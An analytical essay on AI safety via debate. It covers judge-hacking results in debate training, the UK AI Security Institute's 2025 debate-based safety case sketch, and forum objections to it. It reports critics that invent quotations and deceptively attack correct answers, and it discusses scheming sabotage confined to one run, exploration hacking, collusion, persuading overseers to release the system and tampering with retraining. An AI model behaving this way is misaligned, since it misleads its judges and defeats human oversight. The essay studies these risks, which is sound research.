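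This is the best evidence that an opponent can weaken Yudkowsky's objection, but the experiment also supports it, because Bob hacked the judge too. In early runs with no limit on the length of his visible criticism, Bob won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to the DeepMind team's blog post on the study. The main results depended on limiting his criticism to between 50 and 150 words. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. A limit may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle flaw.

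Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capitals, and insisted that Alice's solution contained an irrefutable flaw. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned from his rewards to attack them anyway. With an even weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply made that judge more accurate, although she also used capitals and accusations.

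The DeepMind team tolerates some of this because it keeps only Alice's first answer after training. Bob is meant to act like a determined defence lawyer and may lie if this makes Alice more accurate. Irving and colleagues had the stronger aim of making both debaters honest.

Another test bears on whether the truth is easier to argue for. The researchers used the true answers to train Bob with two different rewards. He learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when rewarded for labeling them right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Training with the true answers was not enough to make him persuasive, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

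A smaller training project, described in a July 2026 update, had worse hacking but also better solutions. It used easier mathematics problems and a small Llama model as the main judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the version with more turns, it first said that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the share of solutions that were correct kept rising.

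These results are compatible, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects many more correct solutions, but being correct triples the chance of winning, so training still rewards correctness. The project therefore supports the claim that debaters learn to exploit judges, but not the claim that answers must get worse as a result. It reported only one run of each kind, so the improvement is weak evidence.

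### Whether the critic needs training

If a critic protects the judge by searching as hard as the debater it opposes, training the critic should matter. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in July 2026 without training any models. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. They selected the solutions that a weaker judge liked best and the criticisms that most lowered the judge's opinion of a solution. This method, called best-of-N, imitates some of the pressure of training.

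On the programming questions, without a critic, selecting solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic, prompted to find flaws, removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no measurable difference. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit from extra criticisms came from averaging the judge's opinion over many of them.

This counts against the idea that both sides need to improve together, but the DeepMind team judged it essential to train Bob alongside Alice, after fixed critics did no better than no critic in its preliminary experiments. The results may differ because Alice can learn to beat a fixed critic over a long training run, but has little chance to do so when the best of a few dozen solutions is chosen. Arcadia Alignment considered its result inconclusive and suggested that training the critic might matter under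 stronger pressure.

It also matters whether the judge checks the claims it is given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a single system defending its own answer, using five pairs of debater and judge models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate improved the verdicts for three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them.

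### Human judges

Experiments on mathematics with AI judges only partly test a claim about people. A mathematical problem has a definite answer, and the DeepMind judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. Persuasion may have more effect on questions of value or research judgement, where the judge has no such check. The original proposal also leaves most of the judging to a model, so the experiments are good evidence about the weaknesses of that arrangement. But a person might ignore Bob's capital letters and be misled by something else.

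People and AI models respond differently to similar debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and several AI judges for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned to argue for one of the statements, and chose again. For comparison, some judges questioned a single advocate instead of reading a debate.

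| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, but the changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and for people questioning an advocate were not. The result for people counts against the strongest form of the objection, since debate moved them towards the truth on balance. They still did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debaters also had no training against these judges, so the experiment gives little evidence of how people would cope with the harder search that worried Yudkowsky.

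Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested persuasive tactics in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had a language model write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first thing they hear. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit.

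The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tactics worked. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was fixed within each story, so this difference may be partly because some stories were easier than others.

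The 8.6-point shift shows that a debate format alone does not make people immune to rhetoric. But the researchers kept the other side's speeches unchanged when they added the tactics, so the opponent could not point them out. Only 30% of readers correctly identified which side was using a tactic. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an opponent who exposed the tactic might have reduced its effect.

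## The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 safety case sketch and the replies to it

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to settle the doubts about equilibria and judges together, for a particular system doing a particular job. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what the developer would need to show. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving wrote it in May 2025 for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Irving was also the first author of the original debate proposal.

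A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. A sketch is a draft of a safety case, written before much of the evidence exists, to find out what is missing.

The sketch concerns an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent might sabotage that research by faking data, running misleading experiments or leaving bugs in code. It works in an offline data centre, where developers send it questions about AI research. The agent runs for perhaps twelve hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent is only slightly superhuman and exclude questions that involve value judgements. A second copy of the model, which advises developers but cannot run code, would need its own safety case.

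The argument that the agent is safe has four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate from drifting past a limit, ε.
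4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

These claims rest on three main assumptions. First, the developer needs evidence that the debaters did not hold back from high-reward strategies during training (exploration guarantees). Second, the protocol must prevent obfuscated arguments from winning. The safety case relies on prover-estimator debate for this, and therefore on stability. Third, the human judges, or the model that imitates them, must reward correct answers reliably enough.

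Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. Their diagram of the safety case has blank boxes where they have no evidence, including the box for stability.

### Whether a low error rate is enough

The fourth claim requires a low-stakes context, where a small number of bad actions cannot cause unacceptable harm. Continued training matters because Paul Christiano's formal definition depends on how many decisions the agent makes between rounds of retraining. If a single decision can cause a loss of at most r, and the agent makes k decisions between rounds, the setting is low-stakes when r × k is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training objective, the agent's total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, grows no faster than r × k × √T. If the agent makes a hundred times as many decisions, this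 limit rises only tenfold.

For a single run of the data centre, Buhl and colleagues argue more simply that effective sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, and that an agent with a low error rate is unlikely to take that many before the reset. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The agent would take two bad actions on average, and its chance of taking ten or more would be about 1 in 25,000.

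A scheming agent would not make its errors independently. Over 100 runs of 200 actions each, an average error rate of 1% allows 200 bad actions. The agent could take all of them in one run and behave perfectly in the other 99, or take ten in each of 20 runs. The claim therefore needs a limit on the errors in every run, which an average does not provide.

Buhl and colleagues address scheming by assuming that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and by using resets meant to stop one run from building on another. But an agent that misbehaves only on one rare kind of question can do so without building on earlier runs. Retraining would correct this if debate caught the bad actions, but the dangerous errors are the ones debate misses.

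Developers also check the finished paper separately. They train a version of the model to debate whether the paper contains false claims, and they use the paper only if it passes all of several debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, all three of three debates would pass it one time in a thousand. A paper that exploits a fixed weakness of the judge could pass all three much more often.

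In the forum comments, one sceptic expected the set-up to fail because the debaters, perhaps together with the model imitating the judge, would persuade a person to let them out. Buhl, who posts as Marie_DB, agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part of the sketch, and added that the authors had said too little about the chance that the set-up would fail through persuasion or because the agent tampered with its own retraining. Such tampering would also undermine the third claim.

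Buhl called this part a stop-gap, since the eventual aim is to cover high-stakes settings, where a few errors could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. Buhl and the sceptic also disagreed about timing. The sceptic expected little or no gap between AI competent enough to be really useful and AI that is radically superhuman. Buhl was more hopeful that there would be a period in which other security measures could contain the system while debate caught subtler sabotage.

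### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

In exploration hacking, a model avoids high-reward behaviour during training so that training does not reinforce it. In a debate, Bob might know a devastating objection to Alice's argument but never raise it, because he does not want people to learn about such objections. Training would then appear to reach an equilibrium only because neither debater tried the better strategy.

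One commenter argued that ruling this out in every case would be almost as hard as alignment. For example, the model might know a password of 20 random letters, which people could check but never guess. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so trial and error in training would never find it, and the rewards would not show that the model was withholding it. A full guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals anything it knows that people can verify, and the commenter saw no clear reason why this should be easier than aligning the model.

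Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in the narrower problem because it only requires showing that a model is not giving up reward on a clear objective, without having to define the vague notion of scheming. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, Bob probably wasn't holding back much better replies. However, her reward would also barely fall if Bob kept avoiding his best replies during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a solution will need new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

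The objection is convincing against a universal guarantee, but the commenter also thought that handling some cases at some levels of capability was very doable. That may be enough for an agent that is only slightly superhuman. In 2026, however, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found initial evidence from small models that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in standard reinforcement learning.

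The sketch also relies on exploration guarantees to address collusion. A commenter who claimed no expertise compared the debaters and the judge to three prisoners whose jailer makes them play a game, and who might cooperate to escape instead of competing for the prize. Buhl replied that a debater who deliberately ignores a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out, so evidence that no such reward remained would count against collusion. The sketch said little about collusion with the judge. Buhl thought the judge model might be too weak to collude, since it needs only human-level ability in a narrow subject.

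Even debaters who try their hardest may fail to find the best strategies. The commenter who gave the password example pointed out that the tree of possible arguments is exponentially large. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the tree is ten levels deep, it has ten billion endpoints, and a million debates would reach at most one in 10,000 of them. Developers also would not know when to stop training, because the debaters would probably keep improving against each other. This weakens one of the sketch's signs of convergence, diminishing returns from further training.

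Debaters do not have to visit every branch if what they learn on one carries over to others, just as a Go program plays well in positions it has never seen. But a Go program only has to beat its opponents, while the first claim requires debaters to play close to optimally. Buhl and colleagues concede that ordinary training might take too long to reach that level or might stop at a poor solution. Guan and Hou's failed training experiments make this a practical concern.

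### Whether the ideal debate finds the truth

Since nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that expands every argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every path through the tree. Running M would take far too much work. The second claim holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as M and M's answers stay mostly true despite small errors.

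The same commenter doubted the part about M's truth, because a reasonable person's judgements might produce something bizarre when combined across an enormous structure, and because some answers may depend on hunches that are hard to justify in words. The authors accept that debate may be unable to establish truths that people or models know only from long experience, which limits its usefulness, but they worry more about false conclusions that survive every step.

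They give the example of an argument that changes a word's meaning between subclaims. Suppose Alice argues that any robust system is ready for use and that this system is robust. In her first subclaim "robust" means able to withstand deliberate attack, and in her second it means having passed ordinary tests. A judge who sees only one subclaim would find nothing wrong with it.

This example also bears on the worry that strong debaters would compete to manipulate the judge. The sceptic who expected the agents to talk their way out doubted that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths to the judge. Buhl was also unsure, but thought honesty more likely to win in recursive debate, because a debater can lose on one inconsistency or manipulative move and cannot bury it among many claims. This reply works for a trick inside a single subclaim but not for a shift in meaning between subclaims,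 because prover-estimator debate, unlike debate with cross-examination, does not punish that kind of inconsistency. The authors hope that a later protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination. The judge-hacking experiments suggest that even a single subclaim can still mislead the judge.

Charlie Steiner, a regular writer on both forums, asked why a developer who can already assume good human input would need debate, rather than having people supervise the agent directly. Buhl replied that people can often assess a criticism they could not have thought of, and that judging one subclaim is quicker and probably easier than judging the whole question. These reasons support using debate to extend good judgement to harder questions, but they don't address bias in how people judge the subclaims.

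That was closer to Steiner's older complaint. In December 2022, Steiner (2022) denied that debate solves outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right training goal. In notes for that series of posts, Steiner rejected any solution that works only if humans converge on sensible behaviour. People in bureaucracies can act against the interests of the whole, and an AI system can deceive the people who rate it.

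One commenter replied to Steiner that the important part of the problem is solved if a reward signal leaves people alive and in charge, because they can fix the remaining failures by trial and error. The commenter was defending training on human ratings, but the argument could also apply to debate. It is less reassuring when the agent helps people decide whether its successor is safe, because a mistake there could remove the chance to try again.

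Irving has called systematic human bias "a big issue" because if people are consistently wrong about the small questions, even the fully expanded debate can be unsafe. Training the debaters to imitate that debate perfectly would not help.

### Judges and unfamiliar questions

Wei Dai raised a related objection to the assumption of good human input, arguing that debate might present judges with questions unlike any they had considered before. Dai argued that people handle such questions through philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for AI systems to learn. Buhl suggested keeping the questions asked in deployment similar to those in training and continuing to train the model that imitates the judge. Dai replied that the problem could begin during training, when a debater might find a strange input that works on a person the way a jailbreak works on a language model.

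Irving broadly agreed with the concern and suggested, among other things, formalising parts of a subject so that proofs and software could replace some human judgements. Dai objected that nobody can quickly become confident that a formal answer to a philosophical problem is correct, and that several promising ones had turned out to be flawed. Irving compared the flawed answers to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a wide range. Dai replied that an AI system would do badly if it relied on Newtonian physics for every physical question, especially if it had adversaries.

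Irving answered that people can know roughly where a theory has been tested without knowing what should replace it. A debater could argue that a question lies outside that tested range, and the system would decline to answer. This would leave some of the AI systems' knowledge unusable. He thought the loss might be acceptable unless success depended on the better theory, for instance in competition between AI systems.

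This reply is more convincing for physics than for philosophy. Physicists can state the energies and distances at which a theory has been tested, but philosophers have no comparable scale for telling when an idea is being applied too broadly. Debaters might therefore dispute the idea's limits as much as the original question.

Irving gave a more technical reply in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also in May 2025. He assumes only that people are wrong on at most a small share, say 1%, of some range of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob chooses a rule for rejecting human answers, which may cover no more than 1% of the questions. Whenever the debate calls for an answer that the rule rejects, Bob may replace it with anything he likes. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive errors in any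 1% of the answers.

It matters which questions the 1% is measured over. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face, and debaters learn to steer half of all debates towards those questions, the judge would be wrong in half of all debates. Bob could prevent this by rejecting answers if the limit applied to the normal range of questions. But he could then also reject nearly every answer on a specialised subject, because questions on that subject make up far less than 1% of the range.

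A commenter illustrated this with a judge who always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of those about all possible programs. Bob could overturn every answer that might help Alice, and she would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the judge.

The limit would restrict Bob more tightly if it applied to the questions that debates actually produce. But the developer would then have to assume that people are reliable on those questions, which Dai doubts.

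The same commenter asked how anyone could check the 1% figure without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger and more expert teams could provide some check. Otherwise, developers would raise the figure until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This method sets the allowance for human error at a level that keeps the system useful, which may be lower than the true error rate.

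### The authors' later doubts

The Institute's page for the sketch by Buhl and colleagues lists no revised edition. In May 2026, however, three of the four authors returned to the subject in a paper that is more pessimistic about the kind of work the sketch was designed for. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage anything.

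The 2025 sketch limited the agent to AI research partly because its authors expected less systematic human bias there. Bowkis and colleagues stress that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear test of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely release a powerful system to see whether it does harm, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Training agents to win human approval also favours errors that reviewers miss, as Yudkowsky warned.

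Splitting up the work may not remove the difficulty, because someone still has to decide, for example, how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Debate can help if each of these judgements is easier than the original question, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

Combining evidence from several experiments is also difficult because their failures may be correlated. Suppose three experiments would each miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if they all fail whenever one shared assumption is false, all three will miss it one time in ten. A judge who assessed each experiment correctly but wrongly treated their failures as independent would underestimate the chance of a miss by a factor of 100.

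Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols, including debate, do not adequately handle evidence of this kind. They propose testing new protocols on problems that only experts can judge, so that researchers can measure whether a protocol brings non-experts closer to the right answer.
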